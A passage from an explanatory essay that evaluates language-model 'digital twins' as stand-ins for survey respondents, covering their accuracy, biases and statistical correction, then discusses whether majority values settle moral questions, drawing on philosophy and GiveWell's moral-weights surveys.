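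The interview contained the answer to about one question in ten, and gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so a much shorter conversation might be nearly as useful.

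The extra information didn't improve predictions in the economic games, in which people decided, for instance, how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on the interview and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions based on demographic labels and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices changed by 0.21 between sessions. This fits the evidence that what people say doesn't reliably predict what they do. A twin made from Ruth's account of herself doesn't include information about what she does when money is at stake.

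Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data beforehand.

### Five hundred answers per person

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) made public the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions, which took each person an average of 2.42 hours over four sessions. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the questions include 19 personality tests, 11 measures of cognitive ability and a study of what people would pay for products. Simulated twins of these respondents were about 72 per cent accurate on questions not used to build them, which is 88 per cent of people's consistency with their own earlier answers.

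Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that nobody had compared those twins with simpler predictions. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether participants would share a news article or accept a hiring algorithm, and had the twins answer the same questions. They measured accuracy as

1 − average miss / range of the scale.

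If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic labels | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

All those answers improved the correlation, but they made the twins no more accurate than demographic labels did. This can happen because a model can rank people correctly without getting closer to their answers. If two people answer 2 and 4, a model that predicts 3 for both misses each by one point. A model that predicts 3 and 5 also misses each by one point, but it ranks them correctly. Still, a correlation of 0.20 means the predictions account for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

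The interview study looks much more encouraging, probably in part because its survey answers came from the same questionnaire as the questions it predicted. Someone's confidence in one institution may well predict their confidence in another. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about matters further from the original 500 questions. They used GPT-4.1 for their main results, and several other models, including newer ones, didn't do much better. For the council, the two studies suggest that Ruth's old answers about the river could help predict her view of the lake, but perhaps not her view of a new bus lane.

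### Averages, extremes and minorities

Twins' errors about individuals like Ruth often don't cancel out, so their average can be wrong about the town too. In the twin study, the twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. The average of n randomly chosen people typically misses by 1/√n standard deviations, so asking ten people would do at least as well. In the interview study, simulations based on demographic labels missed by 0.31 standard deviations. Those based on the interview and surveys missed by 0.16, which a random sample of 40 people would match. Interviewing Ruth could be worthwhile if the council reused the interview for hundreds of questions, but not if it needed only one average.

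The newest large test is Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), which compared twins with the people they represented on nearly 300 questions from three American surveys. The twins used Claude Opus 4.6. Their results differed from the human ones by an average of 12 percentage points, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of questions.

Some totals were accurate even though the answers behind them weren't. On abortion, 60 per cent of the people and 62 per cent of their simulated twins wanted it to be legal in all or most cases, but 11 per cent of the people and none of the twins wanted it to be illegal in all cases. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the human respondents. If learned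 models of voters made the same errors, a minority could lose all its votes.

Bisbee and colleagues' complaint that simulated answers vary too little therefore still applies. Richer information reduces the problem. In the interview study, the simulated answers had 70 per cent of the real standard deviation when the model was given demographic labels, and 87 per cent when it was given the interview and surveys. Using a newer model doesn't necessarily help, since the older GPT-4o lost little of the variation with only demographic labels. Models can also err in opposite directions. On a subset of Pew's questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they are, while Claude Opus 4.6 made them look more moderate, so the council couldn't correct both models by stretching their answers by the same amount.

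The twins' answers also exaggerated what members of a group have in common. In the Pew twins' answers, 97 per cent of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43 per cent in real people's answers. The figures for a favourable view of Israel among Republicans and people who lean Republican were 95 and 58 per cent. The average error was larger for Black adults (15.1 points) than for White adults (12.5), and larger for Republicans (16.1) than for Democrats (13.6).

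Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In the interview study, richer information narrowed such gaps. The difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points with demographic labels and 2.7 points with the interview and surveys, slightly less than the difference in people's own consistency. So the stereotypes aren't inevitable, but the council would have to interview people from the groups that the model gets wrong, and they may be the least likely to agree to a two-hour conversation.

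The twins also answered factual questions correctly too often. In Pew's surveys, 52 per cent of people could identify a right that the First Amendment to the American constitution protects. Among the twins, 98 per cent could, even though the researchers had told the model that not knowing was realistic. People also chose "not sure" about four times as often as their twins did. If most residents have never heard of the lake project, a simulated survey might show firm opinions that hardly anyone holds.

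### Predicting what an experiment would find

Suppose the council wants to know whether a leaflet about otters would increase support for cleaning the lake. It could show the leaflet to half of a group of simulated residents and compare their support with that of the other half. Even if the model misjudged everyone's starting opinion, it might get the difference between the halves right.

Park and colleagues had both people and simulations of them take part in five published experiments. The simulations were good at telling large effects from small ones, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes. With only five experiments, though, a rough 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1.

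They were much worse at predicting how large the effects were. The median overestimate was a factor of 8.2 with demographic labels and 4.9 with the interview and surveys. Anyone who relied on these predictions to plan a real experiment would recruit too few participants, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. If an effect is 4.9 times smaller than expected, the experiment needs 24 times as many people.

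In one of the five experiments, the participants showed no significant effect. The simulations based on interviews also showed none, but those based on demographic labels showed a significant positive effect, and those based on survey answers showed a significant negative one.

Famous experiments can make simulations look better than they are. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. The simulated twins showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one the researchers designed. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic version, so the model could reproduce the published result without predicting how people would behave.

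### Questions newer than the data

A model draws mostly on text written before its training ended, and a twin's personal information is only as recent as the last survey or interview. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) shows how this affected estimates of President Donald Trump's approval. Approval among real Americans fell from 37 per cent in January 2026 to 34 per cent in April, while the twins' figure was 46 per cent both times, close to the real figure from early 2025. The twins were nearly right about Democrats, whose opinion had hardly changed, but missed the decline among Republicans.

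The twins did worse on some newer subjects. A quarter of the people said they had heard a lot about data centres, but that was the answer for 3 per cent of the twins.

Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found a similar pattern for the survey firm Verasight. Their simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight and Pew have an interest in this conclusion because they survey real people, while founders of simulation companies have an interest in the opposite conclusion. However, the errors on Trump's approval differed between the two tests, at about 2 points in one and up to 12 in the other, so a simulation can be far off even on a question that pollsters ask constantly.

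A test on past events can make simulated respondents look more accurate than they are. *ElectionSim* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) simulated American voters from demographic labels and Twitter posts, and matched the result of the 2020 presidential election in 47 of 51 states (counting Washington, DC). But the posts ran until 29 December 2020, eight weeks after the vote, and language models from 2024 could have learned the result from their training text. Most American states are also easy to predict. Three of the four misses were among the 15 battleground states, where a forecast would have been most useful.

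The council has the same problem with the lake. If a pipe burst last week and killed the fish, none of the stored answers would reflect it. The council would have to tell the model about the accident and hope it predicted the town's reaction correctly.

### Correcting the predictions with a few real answers

The council can use the model and also survey a small random sample of residents, using their answers to measure the model's error.

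Suppose a region has 10,000 residents on file, and a model predicts whether each of them supports cleaning the lake. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the predictions average 0.62. The council then picks 400 of these people at random and asks them. For these 400, the predictions average 0.60, but the real answers average 0.52. The model has overstated support by 0.08, so the council subtracts this from the prediction for everyone:

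0.62 − (0.60 − 0.52) = 0.54.

The model's general bias cancels out. If every prediction had been 0.10 higher, the two averages would have been 0.72 and 0.70, and the corrected estimate would still be 0.54.

The council could also ignore the model and report the 0.52. But the model predicts slightly less support for the lake among the 400 people than among the other residents (0.60 against 0.62), so the correction adds 0.02 to the 0.52. This improves the estimate only if the model can tell supporters from opponents, and otherwise just adds noise.

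Statisticians therefore give the difference a weight, w:

estimate = 0.52 + w × (0.62 − 0.60).

When there are many more predictions than answers, the best weight w is the correlation r between predictions and answers across people, multiplied by the standard deviation of the answers and divided by that of the predictions. If the two standard deviations are equal, w equals r, and the estimate is 0.524 when r is 0.2 and 0.534 when r is 0.7. Using the full difference (w = 1) when r is 0.2 would be worse than having no model, because the 400 answers would be only as informative as 250 answers without a model.

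With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is σ²(1 − r²)/n, where σ² is the variance of people's answers. Without a model it is σ²/n. The sample therefore counts as

n / (1 − r²)

people. When r is 0.2, the 400 count as 417, a gain of 4 per cent. When r is 0.7, they count as 784, which is nearly double.

The correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found is an average, and some of their outcomes had much higher correlations. The correlation was 0.56 for how little control people felt they had, which would make 400 answers count as about 580. In the interview study, the correlation was 0.64 for questions with ordered answers. That would be equivalent to surveying at most about 70 per cent more people, because the figure applies to the opinions thought to lie behind the answers, and the recorded answers are usually less strongly correlated.

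A language model may not be necessary for this. In the interview study, an ordinary statistical model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions was right 72.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the language model with the interview and surveys. Unlike the statistical model, the language model can predict answers to a question nobody has answered yet. But the council can't know r for a new question until it has asked some people, so it should start with a small sample and then decide how much weight to give the predictions.

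The method also can't repair a biased sample. If supporters of the lake are more likely to reply, the 400 answers will be too favourable, and the corrected estimate usually will be too. The council has to get the model's predictions without showing it the 400 answers. Otherwise the model will seem more accurate for these people than it is for everyone else, and the correction will be too small.

Correcting the overall average doesn't correct the figure for each group. Suppose farmers are 5 per cent of the region, and the model understates their support while overstating everyone else's. Subtracting 0.08 from the farmers' predictions would make them less accurate. The council could calculate a separate correction for farmers, but a random sample of 400 contains only about 20 of them. On an evenly split question, the margin of error for farmers would be 22 percentage points, or 16 if the model's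 predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with their answers. The council would do better to survey extra farmers and give each one less weight in the overall estimate.

### When the answers come from other models

The correction works only if the 400 answers come from people. *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports concern about AI-written survey responses and participants who don't exist. If chatbots filled in most of the council's forms, their answers might agree closely with the model's predictions. The measured error would then be close to zero, and the council would conclude that the model hardly needed correcting.

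The same answers could later become training data. Some researchers already deliberately train models on other models' judgements. Zhang and colleagues needed the age, race and politics of a million Twitter users, so they had three commercial language models label 10,000 of them. They then used the majority labels to train the software that labelled the rest. If the three models shared a stereotype about how conservatives write, the software would learn it from those labels.

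Repeating this could compound the errors. Suppose each new model learns only from the previous model's answers and keeps 87 per cent of their spread, as the interview-and-survey simulations did with real people's answers. After five rounds, about half of the original spread (0.87⁵) would remain, and rare opinions could disappear from the data. In practice, training data are mixed, so the loss may be less regular, and fresh human answers would slow it. The council can keep out invented participants by drawing names from an address register, but a real resident could still have a chatbot fill in the form.

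## Does what a population values settle what ought to be done?

Suppose the council gets past all these problems and establishes that 70 per cent of residents value a clean river above lower hospital charges. It might then argue like this:

1. Most people in the town value a clean river above lower hospital charges.
2. What most people value ought to guide the town's common decisions.
3. So the town ought to clean the river.

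A survey can provide evidence of what a population values, but the claim that we ought to act on those values is a moral one. Polling people about that claim wouldn't help, because even unanimous agreement would only show that it is popular.

A population that endorses slavery is a better test of the second premise than a choice between a river and a hospital, where the premise seems harmless. Sometimes the population endorses slavery only because the enslaved people are left out of the count. In 1860 they made up about 57 per cent of South Carolina's population, so a poll of everyone there might well have gone against slavery. But a majority can endorse slavery even when everyone is counted. If a society has 900 free people and 100 enslaved people, and 800 of the free people endorse slavery, then at least 80 per cent of the population endorses it. Anyone who accepts the second premise as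 it stands has to conclude that this society ought to keep its slaves.

### What a majority for slavery could show

A weaker premise is that popular values are fallible evidence of what is right. Moss (2022) takes this view in *What questions relevant to EA could be answered by surveying the public?*, a discussion among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He argues that people should give some weight to what others consider valuable if they are unsure which moral theory is correct, or if they care only about wellbeing, because measures of wellbeing are imperfect. For example, if parents score lower on wellbeing than other people but say they value having children, the scores may leave out part of their wellbeing.

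The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 when a majority's agreement is good evidence that it is right. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 16 per cent if each has only a 45 per cent chance. Free people in a slave society profit from slavery and learn their opinions from each other, so their agreement is poor evidence that slavery is right. An observer can see this without first deciding whether slavery is wrong.

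Others think a majority's decision can be legitimate whether or not it is right. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that people disagree about justice but still need common laws, and that majority voting respects them by giving each person's view equal weight. The losers therefore have a reason to respect the result even if they think it mistaken. Thomas Christiano, who also bases democratic authority on equality, argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a majority loses this authority when it denies others their equal standing, so a vote for slavery binds nobody. This limit comes from the principle of equality, so it would hold even if hardly anyone in the society valued equality. On this view, a survey also has less authority than a vote, because Ruth didn't know she was deciding anything when she filled in the form, and most of her neighbours may never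 have received one.

On some relativist views, what is right is whatever a society approves of. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict wrote in 1934 that morality is a convenient term for socially approved habits. If so, slavery is right in a society that approves of it, and a local abolitionist is wrong by definition. A relativist can reply that outsiders may still condemn slavery by their own standards. Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), allows outsiders to call a person or practice evil, but thinks telling someone what he ought to do assumes he shares the relevant commitments. The reply is consistent, but it offers little to the enslaved people, who need a reason that applies to their owners. It is also unclear why the standards of the 800, rather than those of the 100, should count as the society's.

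Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what follows from people's standpoints, but they disagree about which standpoint matters, and therefore about slavery. Sharon Street accepts that a perfectly consistent person with cruel values could have reason to act cruelly, so a consistent slaveholder might not be mistaken. John Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be enslaved would hardly choose principles that allow slavery, but Rawls gets this result by replacing people's actual opinions with a choice under fair conditions.

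Finally, some people deny that popular values are any guide to what is right. Henry David Thoreau told the abolitionists of Massachusetts in 1849 not to wait for a majority, since "any man more right than his neighbors constitutes a majority of one already". This is the simplest answer to the slavery case. However, slaveholders also thought they were more right than their neighbours, and Thoreau gives no procedure for deciding between people who all believe this about themselves.

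The simple argument fails on every view except a kind of relativism that few people would accept once they saw what it implied about slavery. Restricting the second premise can repair it, for example by limiting it to decisions that leave everyone's equal standing intact. The decisions about the river and the hospital meet that condition, so the survey is a good reason to clean the river. But the restriction needs its own moral argument, which the council's survey can't provide.

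### Counting only informed preferences

Another repair is to count what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. John Harsanyi counted the preferences people would have if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

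Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asks what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

These proposals deal with slaveholders who are mistaken, such as a man who thinks enslaved people are content and might change his mind after hearing from them. But a man who knows how they suffer and wants the profits anyway may keep his preference however much more he learns. Excluding malicious preferences doesn't help, since he may only want cheap cotton. Harsanyi and Railton can still condemn slavery because they also count everyone's interests equally. But equal counting is again a moral principle, and more facts would not necessarily lead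 the slaveholder to accept it.

It is also hard to define "informed." Brandt wanted the test to use only facts and logic, so that nobody's values could influence it. But somebody has to choose which facts to present and how vividly. Allan Gibbard pointed out that a vivid awareness of what goes on inside people's bodies might put someone off eating in company, which wouldn't show that dining alone is more rational. The council has the same power on a smaller scale, since it may get different "informed" preferences if it sends everyone a film about otters rather than one about the hospital's patients.

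Reflection might not lead everyone to the same conclusions either. Brandt allowed that fully rational people might support different moral codes. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person may be unable to appreciate all the lives open to her, because the traits that make one life attractive can stop her from seeing what is good about another. If her preference depends on which life she considers first, the council has no single informed preference to count.

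### Would people defer to better reflection?

People who disagree about abortion might still agree on how to settle the question. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) tested this in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* because they wanted to know whether AI systems should follow people's current moral beliefs or some process for improving them. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans recruited online, a sample that was not representative of the country.

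Respondents first judged eight moral questions. About 20 per cent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45 per cent strongly disagreed. Most of those who didn't consider it immoral said they would keep that view even given strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. This is some evidence against convergence, although people may predict their own reactions badly, and the researchers may have chosen a fact that the belief wasn't based on.

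The survey then presented seven ways of reaching a decision, including an elected government, a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree, and "thinking really long about the issue". Respondents said how much they agreed that each leads to a good social policy. They answered again for an imagined future society in which everyone is smarter than the smartest people today, has what they need, considers all perspectives and wants the best solution. Finally, the survey asked them to suppose that this society's process had reached the opposite of their own view, first in general and then on abortion.

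Agreement rose for the imagined society and fell when the result went against the respondent. But even on abortion, people on average agreed with six of the seven. The exception was a policy that their friends and family agree with.

The wording of the questions makes this weaker evidence of a willingness to defer than it sounds. Respondents agreed that such processes produce good policies, but they did not promise to accept a particular law. The description of the future society also came close to stipulating that its decisions would be good. People tend to agree with survey statements whatever the content, and most respondents expected the processes to move towards their own opinions. Support weakened when Hobbhahn and colleagues worded the questions to challenge the result, for instance by giving the decision to people with the opposite moral or political beliefs. *Aligned with who* describes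 a later survey by the same team, who concluded that Americans may be open to AI systems that follow such reflection procedures.

Deferring to a process of reflection raises the original problem again. If 80 per cent of people endorse the process, that is still a fact about what they value, and those who reject it can ask why it should bind them.

### How a charity evaluator used poor people's answers

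GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, has had to decide how much authority to give a real survey. It compares programmes that save lives with programmes that give poor families money, so it needs a "moral weight" for each outcome. One unit of moral weight is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Until 2019, GiveWell set these weights by taking the median of its staff's opinions.

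GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes a survey GiveWell commissioned from the research organisation IDinsight. Interviewers spoke to about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana, whose average consumption was under $300 a year. In one part, respondents imagined a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would lower the risk to 15 in 1,000. They said how much they would pay for it, in instalments, for themselves or their child. The average was $204 for a child under five and $169 for anyone older. Since 200 such reductions would be expected to prevent one death, IDinsight multiplied these averages by 200 to get about $40,800 and $33,800 per life.

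In the other part, respondents chose between two programmes for their community. For example, one would save six children and give $1,000 to each of five families, and the other would save five children and give $1,000 to each of ten families. The interviewers then raised the number of cash transfers in the second programme. Some 54 per cent of respondents eventually switched to the cash programme, and 8 per cent always chose it. The other 38 per cent always chose to save more children, even when the alternative offered $10 million in transfers.

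IDinsight converted the results into GiveWell's units by dividing by $286, its estimate of what it costs to double a poor person's consumption for a year.

| Source of the weights | Preventing the death of a child under five | Preventing the death of an older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, medicine question | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |
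| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2020 (deaths from malaria) | 117 | 83 |

Respondents valued lives more than the staff had, and they prioritized young children, whereas the staff had prioritized older people. GiveWell moved toward the respondents' views on both points but stopped short of the survey's figures. For young children, it moved a little over halfway to the lower estimate. It also cited independent arguments for valuing health more highly, so the survey was not the only reason for the change.

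GiveWell had good reasons for caution. At first, only 34 per cent of respondents correctly said that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than one of 2 in 1,000. In an earlier pilot, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay, so the implied value of a life fell by a factor of 15. Respondents who always chose lives also greatly affected the estimates. In Ghana, where 52 per cent did so, the programme choices implied a value of about $201,000 per life, with a standard error of over $1.3 million. In Kenya, where 24 per cent did, they implied about $14,500, or 51 units, which falls between the staff's two weights.

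For the medicine question, IDinsight followed common practice and used only the answers of the 62 per cent of respondents who passed a test of basic probability. Excluding the rest makes sense if the answers are measurements, because a person who misunderstands the risk can't report what reducing it is worth to her. It is harder to defend if the answers are something like votes, since countries don't require voters to understand probability.

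Some never-switchers said that life is sacred and that nobody can compare it with cash. GiveWell (2020) called such high valuations an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence. So it treated the answers mainly as evidence, which it could discount when they seemed implausible. It also listed reasons why someone might defer more to the answers, such as that wellbeing may consist in getting what one prefers, or that poor people may know better than outsiders what extra money does for them.

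By 2020 GiveWell wanted a weight for every age, but the survey's results were too erratic. They implied a far higher value for seven- and eight-year-olds than for children of six or nine. GiveWell therefore asked roughly 70 of its largest donors how they would choose between saving people of different ages. In setting the weights, it counted the donors' answers for 60 per cent, one staff member's earlier figures for 10 per cent, and years of life lost, which served partly as a stand-in for the survey, for 30 per cent. So the 70 donors had at least twice as much influence on the relative value of different ages as the 1,820 poor people surveyed. GiveWell kept the value of a life relative to income at about 100, a figure the survey had helped to raise.

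GiveWell (2025) lists current weights of 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old, and admits that the approach lacks a clear rationale. It commissioned new pilots in Kenya and India that year. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that warnings about hypothetical bias, time to think and other refinements made the answers no more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still refused any amount of cash in exchange for a child's life. The recurrence of this kind of refusal six years later, despite the changes, makes confusion a less likely explanation and moral conviction a more likely one. If the refusals do reflect moral conviction, GiveWell can't remove the disagreement with a better questionnaire.

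### Those who can't be asked

The survey asked adults what a young child's life is worth because young children can't answer the question themselves. Parents are reasonable proxies because they usually care deeply about their children, but their answers may include their own grief or the cost of raising a child. For stillbirths, GiveWell had only its donors' opinions, which gave a value of about 33.

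Future people can't answer either, although the council's decision about the river may affect them for longer than it affects Ruth. In the discussion with Moss, another participant pointed out that only about 7 per cent of the people who have ever lived are alive now, and asked why their values should be the ones that count. Moss replied that past and future generations plausibly deserve weight too, as far as anyone can know what they valued or will value. Past values are easier to know, because past generations left laws and letters. Future values may depend partly on what people do now. If the town lets the river die, the residents' grandchildren may not miss the otters, but that would be a strange reason to think the loss didn't matter.

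Animals can't answer surveys, but researchers can study their choices. In the 1970s and 1980s, the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins let hens choose between different surroundings and studied what they would give up to get them. Such tests can show which of the available options an animal prefers, but not what it would think of a policy. Some organisations, such as the British charity analysts SoGive, have also asked people how much animal suffering matters. This measures human concern for animals, and it has the same weakness as asking only free people about slavery, because the respondents may benefit from the practice they are judging.

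Some governments instead appoint a representative for future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can challenge public bodies over the long-term effects of their decisions. Future generations can't correct or dismiss the commissioner, so the office depends on an argument about their interests, not on their consent. That argument is still needed when a majority of present voters agrees. On the evidence view, those voters may be biased against people who can't object, and on the legitimacy view, giving voters an equal say can't justify a decision to people who had no say.

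### Being asked without being able to decide

Even people who can answer may have no influence on the result. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked citizen participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation on the fourth rung and classed it as tokenism when nothing guarantees that officials will act on what they hear. An organisation can then cite the consultation to defend a decision it had already made.

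Researchers have raised the same worry about machine learning. In *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023) examine the move from collecting people's preferences to involving them in design, and propose ten dimensions for evaluating participation by people without technical training. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) cites their paper as one of several that found limited evidence of equitable partnerships with participants. It also reports concerns about "participation-washing".

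Whoever writes the question holds part of the power. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses school assignment as its example and argues that satisfying individual preferences over limited places may hold back social justice. A family can rank the schools on a list but can't use the ranking to demand a better school nearby. Similarly, GiveWell's respondents could choose between lives and cash, but the tasks didn't let them propose a different programme or funder.

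IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* replies that somebody's values will decide how GiveWell spends its money ($397 million in 2024), and that without a survey they would be those of staff and donors. This argument is sound, since limited influence for the people surveyed is better than none. IDinsight also says that the 2019 answers pushed GiveWell to give more to health charities, and suggests that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations in the world. These claims need more caution, because IDinsight ran the survey and GiveWell itself reported that the new weights had no major effect on its recommended allocations in 2019.

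The weights may matter more now. According to GiveWell's 2025 account, doubling the value of consumption would lift some income programmes above its funding threshold. But in *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, GiveWell estimated only a 15 per cent chance that a new full survey, if funded, would change its ratio of lives to income by more than half. That forecast may be accurate, but it also indicates that GiveWell expected respondents to have little influence.

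Ruth's council could apply a similar test before it sends out the form. It could write down which results would make it choose the river or the hospital, and which rights and interests it will protect whatever people answer. If it can't name any result that would change its plan, it should tell residents what it has decided and why, instead of sending the form.
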